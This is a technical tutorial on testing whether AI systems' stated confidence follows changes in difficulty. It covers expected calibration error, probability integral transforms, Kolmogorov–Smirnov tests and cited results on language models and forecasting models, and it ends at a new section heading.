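# Testing whether an AI system's confidence follows changing difficulty

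## Forecasts, outcomes and difficulty in a deployment stream

Many AI systems attach a probability to what they produce, and people base rules on it. For example, a company may let a program answer a customer if the program gives its answer at least a 90% chance of being right, and otherwise send the customer to a member of staff. The rule works only if the probabilities match how often the answers are right, which statisticians call calibration. Of all the answers to which a calibrated system gives a 90% chance of being right, 90% are right.

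A system's average confidence can match its accuracy over a whole year even if its confidence doesn't follow changes in difficulty. For example, a system may give every answer an 85% chance of being correct, but be right more often than that in months when its task is easy and less often in months when it is hard. Its accuracy over the year can still average 85%. Meteorologists and econometricians developed tests that check for such faults using only a record of forecasts and outcomes. These tests also apply to AI systems in use.

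### What the stream contains

A deployment stream is the sequence of forecasts that a system issues in use, each later paired with its outcome. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, hold that an evaluator should use only these pairs, whatever the source of the forecasts. The order of the pairs also matters. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, describes a weather forecaster who each day gives a probability for the next day's weather, already knowing how all the earlier forecasts turned out.

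Three kinds of output will come up. A classifier picks one answer from a list and gives a probability that the answer is right. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) examines one that can read a support ticket and give a probability for each possible category. The surrounding code compares the highest probability with a threshold, then answers or passes the ticket to a person. A monitor reads an item, such as a message or a command that another AI system wants to run, and gives a probability that the item is harmful. The outcome is 1 if the classifier's answer is right or the monitored item is harmful, and 0 otherwise. A forecaster of a number, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, gives a probability distribution over the possible values, and the outcome is the actual value.

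A distribution over a number can be written as a cumulative distribution function (CDF), F, where F(x) is the probability that the outcome will be x or less. F(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. If F(30) = 0.9 in a forecast of tomorrow's temperature, the forecast gives a 90% probability that the temperature will be 30 degrees or below. Most of the later tests start from the probability integral transform, which is the value of the CDF at the outcome that occurred.

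The confidence of a classifier or a monitor is the probability it attaches to its output. When a system forecasts a number, a narrower predicted distribution means a more confident forecast. The usual measure of the distribution's spread is the standard deviation. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the centre and about 95% within two.

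Difficulty is how uncertain the outcome is, or how likely the system is to be wrong, given what anyone could have known at the time. Evaluators can seldom measure it directly, but Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) built a test that makes this possible in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They gave language models a person's sex and minimum age, and asked for a guess at the age of death and the probability that the guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the true probability of success for every possible guess. A question's difficulty is then 1 minus the highest probability of success that any guess could have. For a man who has already reached 80, difficulty is low when the margin is 20 years and high when it is 1 year.

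A deployment stream often has easy periods, in which difficulty stays low, and hard periods, in which it stays high. A new product may bring weeks of unfamiliar tickets, and a stormy season may bring months of erratic demand.

### Calibration and its usual measure

No single forecast can show whether a system is calibrated. If a classifier gives its answer a 70% chance, the answer is either right or wrong, and, as Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out, the probability misses by 0.3 in one case and by 0.7 in the other. Seven right answers out of ten such forecasts would match it exactly. Calibration is therefore a property of collections of forecasts. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the definition that most machine-learning work uses. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if,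 for every value p between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

When a forecast is a distribution over a number, the corresponding requirement is that 95% of outcomes fall inside the 95% prediction intervals, and likewise at every other level (Valentin, 2026, *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*).

A reliability diagram displays the comparison for a classifier. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, computes the mean confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and plots one against the other. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

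$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|.$$

Here n is the number of answers and n_m the number in bin m. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through a toy case with nine pictures and five bins of equal width, three of which contain answers. Two answers have confidences between 0.4 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.545, and one is right, so the gap between mean confidence and accuracy is 0.045. Four lie between 0.6 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.6875, and three are right, so the gap is 0.0625. The last three lie above 0.8, with a mean of about 0.867, and two are right, so the gap is 0.2. Weighted by 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9, the gaps add up to an ECE of about 0.104.

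The ECE groups answers only by their confidence. Its formula does not include when an answer came or how hard the question was. A low ECE on the whole stream establishes calibration on average, meaning that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies when the evaluator pools all the answers.

That standard is easy to meet without skill. Pavlovic gives the example of a model that answers "cat" with 70% confidence for each of ten pictures, seven of which show cats, and so has an ECE of zero. Dawid makes the same point about a weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as each day's forecast.

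### Two running examples

The examples from here on use two invented systems. Each works on a stream that alternates between long easy and hard periods of equal length, so half of its forecasts fall in each kind of period.

Example A is a classifier that is right 98% of the time in easy periods and 72% of the time in hard ones, but always gives its answer an 85% chance of being right. Michael and colleagues define overconfidence as mean confidence minus accuracy. Using that definition, the expected results for 1,000 answers are as follows.

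| Part of the stream | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy periods | 500 | 490 | 98% | 85% | −13 points |
| Hard periods | 500 | 360 | 72% | 85% | +13 points |
| Whole stream | 1,000 | 850 | 85% | 85% | 0 |

The overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.85. Every answer has the same confidence, so they all land in one bin, and the ECE is |0.85 − 0.85| = 0. The reliability diagram has a single point, and it sits on the diagonal. Yet A is 13 points underconfident throughout the easy periods and 13 points overconfident throughout the hard ones. (Real language models lean the same way: the eleven that Michael and colleagues tested were underconfident on the easiest tasks and most overconfident on hard ones.)

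The system's confidence is 85% in both easy and hard periods, so no confidence threshold can separate them. If the company accepts answers at 80% confidence or more, it accepts everything, and in hard periods 28% of those answers are wrong, nearly twice the 15% that the confidence implies. If it sets the threshold at 90%, it accepts nothing, and staff have to check every answer even in easy periods, when 98% are right.

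Example B is a forecaster of a number. The outcomes follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with standard deviation 0.5 in easy periods and 1.5 in hard ones. B always issues the equal mixture of the two distributions, as if a coin toss decided each time which of them the outcome would come from. Its CDF is the average of the two normal CDFs:

$$F(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{x}{0.5}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{x}{1.5}\right),$$

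where Φ is the CDF of a normal distribution with centre 0 and standard deviation 1. Half of the outcomes do come from each distribution, so the pooled outcomes follow the mixture exactly. The interval from −1.92 to 1.92, to which B gives 90%, contains 90% of all outcomes. But it contains 99.99% of them in easy periods and only 80% in hard ones. For the interval from −0.54 to 0.54, to which B gives 50%, the shares are 72% and 28%.

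Gneiting and colleagues call a system like B a climatological forecaster, meaning that it always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, whatever the present conditions. They contrast it with an ideal forecaster, which issues the true distribution each time. In their illustration, the centre of the true distribution varies randomly from one occasion to the next. In B, the centre stays fixed while the spread changes, and each change lasts.

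If nothing available in advance distinguished easy periods from hard ones, difficulty in the sense above would not vary, and A would be right to give a probability of 85% throughout. Constant confidence is harder to defend when periods are long and outcomes arrive early enough to be useful, because anyone who sees recent outcomes can soon tell which kind of period it is. Among 20 consecutive answers, A makes 0.4 errors on average in an easy period and 5.6 in a hard one.

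### Looking for the fault without labels

A measured gap between confidence and accuracy may be due to chance. Khan and Misri simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier on a group of 25 questions and found that an expected calibration error as high as 0.20 could arise by chance. Statistical tests can help distinguish such chance gaps from real miscalibration. Valentin argues that engineers who must approve a system for safety-critical use need a pass-or-fail test of this kind more than a score that requires interpretation.

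A test begins with a null hypothesis, a precise claim that the data might contradict, such as "this system is calibrated". The evaluator computes a statistic from the data and rejects the claim if the statistic falls in a range that would be improbable if the claim were true. The false-alarm rate, or significance level, is the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis. The evaluator chooses it in advance. NIST's *Product and Process Comparisons*, a chapter of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives 10%, 5% and 1% as the common choices. Many tests also yield a p-value, which is the probability of getting a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Rejecting whenever the p-value is below 5% gives a false-alarm rate of 5%.

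Power is the probability that a test rejects a false null hypothesis. The evaluator cannot set it directly. It increases with the amount of data and the size of the discrepancy, but only if the discrepancy is of a kind the statistic measures. A test can have high power against one fault and none against another, so a pass means little unless the evaluator knows which faults the test could have detected.

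A test that only counts right answers does not reveal the fault in Example A. Suppose the null hypothesis is that each of 1,000 answers is right with probability 0.85, independently of the others. The count then averages 850 with a standard deviation of √(1000 × 0.85 × 0.15) ≈ 11.3, and a test that rejects at 827 or fewer, or at 873 or more, has a false-alarm rate just under 5%. The null hypothesis is false for A, because half of its answers are right with probability 0.98 and half with probability 0.72. But A's count also averages 850, and its standard deviation is slightly smaller, √(500 × 0.98 × 0.02 + 500 × 0.72 × 0.28) ≈ 10.5. The test therefore rejects A about 3% of the time, less often than it would reject a system with no fault, and a longer stream would not help.

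If the periods were labelled, an evaluator could detect A's errors. Under the null hypothesis, the expected number of correct answers among the 500 from hard periods is 425, with a standard deviation of 8, and A gets about 360. Evaluators do find cancelling errors this way when they have labels. Khan and Misri grouped questions by type and number of options, and the average ECE of the groups was 0.143, compared with 0.073 for the pooled questions. Lane describes a reliability diagram that splits each bin by features of the input, which the evaluator must have. Valentin recommends grouping forecasts by their stated uncertainty and testing each group separately, which requires no outside label. This method fails in examples A and B because the stated uncertainty never changes, so all the forecasts fall into one group.

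If nobody has labelled the periods, and pooling and sorting the forecasts and outcomes have not revealed the fault, we can still examine their order. StatLect's *Autocorrelation* defines autocorrelation, the basic measure of pattern in an ordered sequence, as the linear correlation between two terms of the same sequence. The lag is the fixed number of steps between the two terms, so neighbouring terms have a lag of one. Daily temperatures have a strong positive autocorrelation at lag one because warm days tend to follow warm days, while successive rolls of a die have none.

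Dawid gives a reason to expect the order of outcomes to help. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities have settled at the long-run rate of some event, so the forecaster passes the ordinary calibration check. Dawid proposes looking only at the occasions right after the event occurs. If trials are independent, as the forecaster assumes, the event is as frequent on those occasions as on all the others, but it generally isn't if each outcome depends on the one before. Applied to example A, the check needs no difficulty labels. A right answer more probably comes from an easy period, where another right answer is likely to follow, so A is right about 87% of the time after a right answer and about 74% after a wrong one. Its confidence is 85% in both cases. The difference depends on the length of the periods. If easy and hard questions arrived in random order, both accuracy figures would be 85%.

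## Evidence that average calibration hides insensitivity to difficulty

Examples A and B show the fault in its pure form, because their confidence never changes. Most real systems adjust their confidence somewhat, and many have other faults too. Three faults are easy to confuse. A system can be overconfident on easy and hard questions alike. Its confidence can rank items badly, so that wrong answers often get higher confidence than right ones. Or its confidence can be right on average but change too little with difficulty.

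The table compares four invented classifiers. Each answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and is right on 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones.

| Classifier | Confidence, easy | Confidence, hard | Mean overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 90% | 60% | 0 | 0.70 |
| Overconfident everywhere | 98% | 68% | +8 points | 0.70 |
| Ranks badly | 80% or 100%, at random | 35% or 85%, at random | 0 | 0.60 |
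| Moves too little | 76% | 74% | 0 | 0.70 |

AUROC, the usual measure of ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so replacing 90% and 60% with 76% and 74% leaves it unchanged. A good AUROC therefore doesn't show that confidence changes enough with difficulty. A poor AUROC doesn't show that it changes too little either, because if every question were equally hard, a classifier could correctly give them all the same confidence and have an AUROC of 0.5. The ECE can also miss confidence that changes too little. If a classifier's confidence is always 74% or 76%, ten bins of equal width put all its answers in the same bin, and the ECE is zero as long as average confidence equals overall accuracy.

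*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimates a language model's chance of success from records of that model's earlier attempts. The AUROC of these estimates was 0.08 higher than that of the confidence the model stated in words. The lead shrank to 0.05 in comparisons between questions of equal difficulty, defined as questions solved by the same number of three other models. So part of the higher AUROC came from telling hard questions from easy ones.

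### Confidence that moves too little

Overconfidence and insensitivity can be written as two separate numbers. Let p be the probability that a model's answer to a question is right, m the average of p over all questions, and c the model's mean confidence on questions with that p. As a rough description,

$$c = m + a + b\,(p - m), \qquad\text{so}\qquad c - p = a + (1-b)(m-p).$$

Here a is the average overconfidence, and b is how many points confidence changes when p changes by one point. If a = 0 and b is below 1, the model is overconfident on questions harder than average and underconfident on easier ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have observed it in people since the 1970s.

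Michael and colleagues estimated something close to 1 − b for eleven language models on LifeEval, their life-expectancy task, which varies difficulty mainly through the width of the range around the guessed age at death. For each model, they computed how steeply overconfidence rises with difficulty. The slope is about 0 if confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and about 1 if confidence doesn't change with difficulty. (This reading assumes that the models' guesses are nearly as good as possible. Ten of the eleven scored between 53.0% and 54.5%, and the best possible score was 56.8%.) Results from six of the models show that average calibration doesn't reliably indicate the slope.

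| Model | Mean score | Mean confidence | Average overconfidence | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | +2.8 points | 0.05 |
| GPT-o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | −0.1 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 63.6% | +9.8 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | −4.2 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | +5.3 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | +26.8 | 1.00 |

GPT-o3's mean confidence matches its score almost exactly, but its confidence falls by only about 8 points when difficulty rises by 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the same slope but is nearly 10 points overconfident. GPT-4o is less overconfident on average than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its slope is three times as steep. Claude Haiku 3 is very overconfident and almost completely insensitive to difficulty.

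Across all models, mean confidence was 34.2% when the guess had to be within 1 year of the truth, and the true chance of success was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, mean confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. The true chance rose by 82 percentage points while confidence rose by 46, so b is about 0.56.

Michael and colleagues explain the effect as regression to the mean, an account they take from research on human judgment. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Difficulty affects accuracy directly but confidence only indirectly, so when difficulty changes, confidence stays closer to its average than accuracy does. On this account, the effect can occur without any motive to appear confident.

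A hard-easy effect isn't always a mistake. A forecaster who can only partly tell hard questions from easy ones should keep each probability fairly close to the average, and will then be overconfident on the questions that are actually hardest. This justification mostly doesn't apply to the models on LifeEval, because every question states all the facts that determine its difficulty. DeepSeek-R1's slope shows that a model can use those facts well. But all the questions are of one kind, and the models may have seen the official life tables in training, so the slopes could be quite different on other tasks. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

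Eleven somewhat newer models were all overconfident on average when they forecast real quantities. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked the models 1,000 questions, such as how large the silver supply deficit would be in 2025. The models could search a fixed collection of earlier news articles, and had to give a range with a 90% chance of containing the answer. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained the answer 79.1% of the time, and the worst, DeepSeek v3.2, 61.5%.

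The ranges also widened too little on hard questions. Qin and Andriushchenko treat repeated searching as a sign that a question is hard. The ranges contained the answer about 86% of the time when a model searched once and 65% when it searched five times. By that measure, they fell short of the 90% target by about 4 points on the easiest questions and 25 on the hardest. Both percentages pool all eleven models, so some of the drop could have come from weaker models searching more often.

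All eleven models gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the truth. This is weaker evidence of sensitivity to difficulty than it looks, because Qin and Andriushchenko divided both the width and the error by the true value. Dividing two quantities by the same number can make them rise and fall together even if they are unrelated.

### How opposite errors cancel

In QuantSightBench the errors mostly have the same sign, so the average at least reveals that something is wrong. When errors have opposite signs, the average can hide them completely. If r₁ to r_H are the errors in H groups of equal size, then

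$$\left|\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} |r_h| .$$

The left side is the error after pooling the groups, and the right side is the typical error within a group. The two are equal only if no group's error offsets another's. In example A, the errors are +13 and −13 points, so the left side is 0 and the right side is 13.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses this inequality to measure how much pooling hides. Time series foundation models are large neural networks that learn from many kinds of data and can forecast a new series, such as electricity use, without further training. Each forecast covers many steps ahead, such as each of the next 48 hours, and the steps serve as the groups. The forecast gives values that the outcome should fall below with stated probabilities, at nine levels from 10% to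 90%. The error is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the share of outcomes that fall below the value, averaged over the nine levels.

The study covers 14 models and 55 datasets. The typical error at a single step was larger than the pooled error in 98% of the model-dataset combinations, and 40% larger on average. Chance alone would produce some gap, but the gap was statistically significant in 82% of the combinations that allowed a test. In the most striking case, Moirai-Small forecast hourly traffic speeds in Seattle with a pooled error of 0.008, which looks almost perfect. Its typical error at a single step was 0.098, and at some times of day the error reached 38 percentage points.

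Errors that cancel when forecasts are pooled can come from a misplaced centre as well as from a spread that doesn't follow difficulty. When Moirai-Small predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10th percentile because it had put the peaks too high. The same forecasts looked well calibrated after pooling.

Correcting the average doesn't remove errors of this kind. Isotonic recalibration, a common repair, replaces a model's stated probabilities with the frequencies observed in past data. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, recalibration on the earliest 20% of forecasts cut the pooled error by 37%, but the typical error at a single step by only 19%. The gap between them grew by 24%. The repair applies the same correction to every forecast, so a change that reduces the error at steps with too many outcomes below a stated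 value increases it at steps with too few. The paper proves that no correction of this type can bring the typical error below half the original gap. Example A has the same problem, because any replacement for its 85% that fits the easy periods better will fit the hard periods worse.

In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for miscalibrated groups that nobody had defined in advance, unlike obvious groups such as hours of the day. They calculated a residual for each answer by subtracting the stated probability from the outcome (1 or 0). They then trained a neural network to arrange the inputs so that local averages of the residuals were as far from zero as possible, which placed inputs with similar residuals near each other. A penalty on very small neighbourhoods stopped the network from isolating single answers and fitting noise. A negative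 average in a region indicates overconfidence, and a positive average indicates underconfidence.

In a simulation with one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated cluster, the overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's method still recovered the hidden errors, with a correlation of 0.95 between estimated and true values. They then applied it to twelve language models on four sets of questions. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the calibration error of the worst region, measured with a smoothed version of the ECE, was at least 0.06 higher than that of the whole test set. These regions held 41% of the test questions on average. In some of the other combinations, the model was overconfident by a similar amount nearly everywhere. Each region contains similar inputs, but the method doesn't measure how hard those inputs are.

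### What a model's answers reveal about difficulty

If a system's confidence barely changes with difficulty, the system may have no information about difficulty, or its confidence may not reflect the information it has. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared several signals that an evaluator can take from a language model, using 500 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks, HARP and E2H-AMC. For each model, a problem's difficulty was the share of seven other models that got it wrong.

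One of the best signals of difficulty was the instability of a model's answers. Bao and colleagues reworded each problem in seven ways without changing its meaning and counted how many of the 21 pairs of answers disagreed. This count had a rank correlation with difficulty of 0.53 on HARP and 0.56 on E2H-AMC. (A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.) Solution length did about as well, at 0.57 and 0.49. The correlations were lower for the confidence the model stated as a number (0.39 and 0.29) and lower still for the average uncertainty of its word-by-word predictions (0.24 and 0.26).

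Instability still correlated with difficulty among problems that the model had solved, at 0.42 and 0.55, so the correlation does not arise only because wrong answers are unstable. The models' behaviour therefore contains information about difficulty that their stated confidence captures less well. The comparison is rough, because the number of models behind each figure varied from four to eight.

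The study doesn't show how much stated confidence changes as difficulty changes. Rank correlation, like AUROC, depends only on order, so it would be perfect for a model whose confidence rose steadily from 74% to 76% as problems got easier. Bao and colleagues measured how difficult the problems were for other models, but a problem that most models get wrong may be easy for the one under test.

### What happens over time

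An operator also needs to know whether hard questions come in long runs, and whether confidence falls when such a run begins. These studies provide little evidence on either question because most of their data are not ordered in time.

| Study | Data | Order in time |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Separate questions about lifespan | None: a benchmark that anyone could shuffle |
| Bao and colleagues | Benchmark problems, mostly mathematics | None |
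| Kobalczyk and van der Schaar | Four benchmarks, treated as independent draws | None |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026 | Dated, but pooled for analysis |
| *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* | Forecasts of time series | Ordered, but without a test of whether errors persist from one forecast to the next |

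The time series study contains a hint that errors change over time. Recalibration cut the pooled error by 67% when it used a random sample of forecasts, but by only 37% when it used the earliest ones, probably because early errors are a poor guide to later ones.

A direct check would compute probability integral transform (PIT) values and test whether earlier values help predict later ones. No published study appears to have done this with a language model's outputs. The test would be pointless on a shuffled benchmark, because shuffling destroys any pattern over time.

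Economists use such tests routinely. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026), which studies forecasts of US inflation, applies the Ljung–Box test to PIT values. This test checks whether the autocorrelations at several lags, taken together, are larger than chance would produce. A few neural network studies run similar checks. *Neural Lévy SDE for State–Dependent Risk and Density Forecasting* (2025), for example, reports the autocorrelations of a network's PIT values up to lag 20.

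The closest case to the fault in example B is in *Recurrent Barycenter Encoder* (2026), which tests a machine-learning forecaster on Bitcoin, the S&P 500 share index and the North Atlantic Oscillation, a measure of air pressure patterns. The paper applies the Ljung–Box test to the PIT values and to their squared distances from the mean, which are large when an outcome falls far from the centre of its forecast on either side. The S&P 500 forecasts passed both tests, and the North Atlantic Oscillation forecasts failed both. The Bitcoin forecasts passed on the values (p = 0.13) but failed on the squares (p = 0.0007). Earlier Bitcoin outcomes were little help in predicting whether the next would be above or below its forecast, but large misses tended to cluster. Forecasts whose spread adjusts too little between calm and volatile periods would produce this pattern.

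## The probability integral transform and tests of uniformity

The PIT value of a forecast is the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. If the forecast has the CDF F and the outcome is Y, then

$$U = F(Y).$$

Gneiting and colleagues trace the idea back at least to Pearson in 1933. Suppose a system forecasts the highest temperature on each of three days as a normal distribution.

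| Day | Centre | Standard deviation | Outcome | Standard deviations from centre | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20° | 2° | 23° | +1.5 | Φ(1.5) = 0.933 |
| 2 | 15° | 4° | 13° | −0.5 | Φ(−0.5) = 0.309 |
| 3 | 18° | 1° | 18.2° | +0.2 | Φ(0.2) = 0.579 |

The forecast for day 1 assigned a probability of 93.3% to a temperature of 23° or lower. U depends on the size of the miss relative to the stated spread. With a standard deviation of 4° instead of 2°, the same 3° miss would have given U = Φ(0.75) = 0.773.

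### Why correct forecasts give uniform values

A single value of U is neither good nor bad, but correct forecasts produce a known pattern over many occasions. Suppose that F is the true distribution of Y, and that it is continuous and strictly increasing, so that each probability u between 0 and 1 belongs to exactly one outcome, F⁻¹(u). Then

$$P(U \le u) = P\bigl(F(Y) \le u\bigr) = P\bigl(Y \le F^{-1}(u)\bigr) = F\bigl(F^{-1}(u)\bigr) = u.$$

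The third equality holds because F is the true CDF of Y. U is therefore below 0.1 on 10% of occasions, below 0.5 on half of them, and so on, which is the definition of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The shape of F has dropped out of the result. An evaluator can therefore pool PIT values from narrow and wide forecasts, or from forecasts of temperature and of electricity demand. (For yes-or-no outcomes, F has jumps, and U is uniform only with an added random draw.)

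Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, call a forecaster with uniform PIT values probabilistically calibrated. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, proved that the PIT values are both uniform and independent if each one-step-ahead forecast is the true distribution given the full past of the series. A uniformity test doesn't check independence.

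### Reading the histogram

The simplest check is a histogram of the PIT values, which should be roughly flat. Any departure from flatness gives a clue to the fault. The table shows the expected share of values in some of ten equal bins when the true distribution is normal.

| Forecast | Lowest bin | Each of the two middle bins | Highest bin | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 10% | 10% | Flat |
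| Spread half the true one | 26% | 5% | 26% | U |
| Spread twice the true one | 0.5% | 19% | 0.5% | Hump |
| Centre too high by half a standard deviation | 22% | About 9% | 4% | Slope |

In the second row, the forecast's standard deviation is half the true one. The forecast's 10th percentile lies 1.28 of its own standard deviations below the centre, which is only 0.64 true standard deviations, so 26% of outcomes fall below it.

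A histogram shows the direction of an error, which a single calibration score does not. *TORNADO* (2026) compares several AI methods for forecasting a simulated fluid flow. Two of them had similar calibration errors, but one had a bell-shaped histogram because its forecasts were too widely spread, and the other had a U-shaped histogram because its forecasts were too narrowly spread.

A histogram's shape doesn't identify a fault with certainty. Gneiting and colleagues write only that U-shaped histograms "often" come from narrow forecasts, and a changing bias can produce the same shape. If the spread is right but half the forecasts are centred one standard deviation too high and the other half one too low, each end bin of a ten-bin histogram gets 20% of the values and each of the two middle bins gets 6%.

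The number of bins can also affect the result. Gneiting and colleagues consider 10 or 20 generally adequate. In *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021) plotted the same 250 values in two histograms, with a 95% confidence interval for each bin. Every bar stayed within its interval with 20 bins, but some fell outside with 50.

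A more striking case went unnoticed for several years in isotonic distributional regression, a popular method for turning single-number forecasts into distributions. The method learns from past pairs of forecasts and outcomes, and assumes only that higher forecasts go with higher outcomes. Many studies had reported that it was well calibrated. In *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression*, Biegert, Resin and colleagues (2026) applied it to three-day wind speed forecasts from an AI weather model, at 2,048 points around the globe and 732 times in 2020. The histogram of the roughly 1.5 million PIT values looked close to flat with 17 bins, but with 100 bins it had tall spikes at 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/4.

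The spikes come from how the method calculates probabilities. It groups past cases with neighbouring forecasts into blocks and calculates the probability of an outcome at or below a given value as the share of such outcomes in the block. A block of six cases can produce only multiples of 1/6. Any block with an even number of cases can produce 1/2, but only a block whose size is a multiple of seven can produce 1/7, so simple fractions turn up most often. Each of the 17 wide bins averages a spike with the sparse stretches beside it. Smoothing the forecast distributions removed the spikes and hardly changed overall accuracy, but it made the histogram uneven in other ways.

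### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bins. For each u between 0 and 1, the evaluator computes the share of the N PIT values that are at or below u. This share, as a function of u, is the empirical CDF of the values. For uniform values it should be close to u itself, which is a diagonal line on a graph. The test statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two:

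$$D_N = \sup_{0\le u\le 1}\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[U_t \le u] - u\right|.$$

The symbol **1**[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The test rejects uniformity if the gap is larger than a critical value, which for a false-alarm rate α is approximately

$$c_\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2N}}.$$

For a year of daily forecasts (N = 365) and α = 5%, Valentin gives the value as √(3.689/730) ≈ 0.071. If the forecasts put 30% of the probability below some point each day, they can pass the test with anywhere from about 23% to 37% of outcomes below those points. The expected gap is 0.20 for the biased forecaster in the table of shapes and 0.16 for the one with half the true spread, so a year of data would almost certainly reveal either.

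Säilynoja and colleagues note that the test is relatively insensitive to faults in the tails, where PIT values are near 0 or 1. The Anderson–Darling test, one of several that *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* applies alongside it, gives more weight to departures there. Diebold and colleagues object that a rejection alone doesn't show what is wrong with the forecasts, so they prefer to start from graphs. Säilynoja and colleagues combine a test with a graph by drawing a band around the diagonal that contains the whole empirical CDF of uniform values 95% of the time. If the curve leaves the band, where it does so helps identify the fault.

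The critical value assumes that the forecast distribution is known without error and that the PIT values are independent. Neither assumption is safe in practice. A forecaster that always issues the long-run distribution usually has to estimate it from past outcomes. *Why Empirical p-Values Are Not Uniform* (Lis, 2026) shows that the estimation error adds to the gap. With n past outcomes and m new ones, the typical gap is proportional to √(1/m + 1/n) instead of √(1/m). If m and n are both 365, the typical gap is about 40% larger, and a test with the critical value of 0.071 would reject about 31% of the time even if nothing had changed between the two years.

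Dependence can distort the test in the other direction. In *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, Tesso and Vehtari (2026) study models that forecast each observation after learning from all the others. The overlap in training data makes the PIT values dependent and their empirical CDF less variable, so standard tests reject less often than they should. Runs of similar PIT values instead cause extra false alarms.

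### Folding the values to measure coverage

People often judge forecasts of numbers by their prediction intervals, and a small change to the PIT makes the two approaches identical. The folded PIT is

$$V = |2U - 1|.$$

V is 0 if the outcome fell at the forecast's median and close to 1 if it fell far into either tail. The three temperature forecasts have V = 0.866, 0.383 and 0.159.

The central interval at level λ leaves out a probability of (1 − λ)/2 on each side. For λ = 0.9, it runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The outcome falls inside exactly when

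$$\frac{1-\lambda}{2} \le U \le \frac{1+\lambda}{2}.$$

Multiplying by 2 and subtracting 1 turns this into −λ ≤ 2U − 1 ≤ λ, which is the same as V ≤ λ. The share of outcomes inside their λ intervals, called the coverage, is therefore

$$\hat c(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[V_t \le \lambda],$$

and this is the empirical CDF of the folded values. All three temperatures fell inside their 90% intervals because all three values of V are below 0.9, and two fell inside their 50% intervals. If U is uniform, it lies between (1 − λ)/2 and (1 + λ)/2 with probability λ, so V is uniform too. One Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on V therefore checks coverage at every level at once.

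Valentin compares this with testing the levels separately. Ten independent tests at 5% would give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the tests. That is stricter than necessary, because the same outcomes determine coverage at neighbouring levels, so the results tend to agree. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov critical value accounts for this overlap.

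Folding also makes errors of spread easier to detect. If the spread is too narrow, the empirical CDF of U is too high on the left of the graph and too low on the right. Folding adds the two gaps. For the forecaster with half the true spread, the largest gap rises from 0.16 to 0.32. The critical value is proportional to 1/√N, so detecting a gap twice as large takes about a quarter as many forecasts.

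### Testing only for overconfidence

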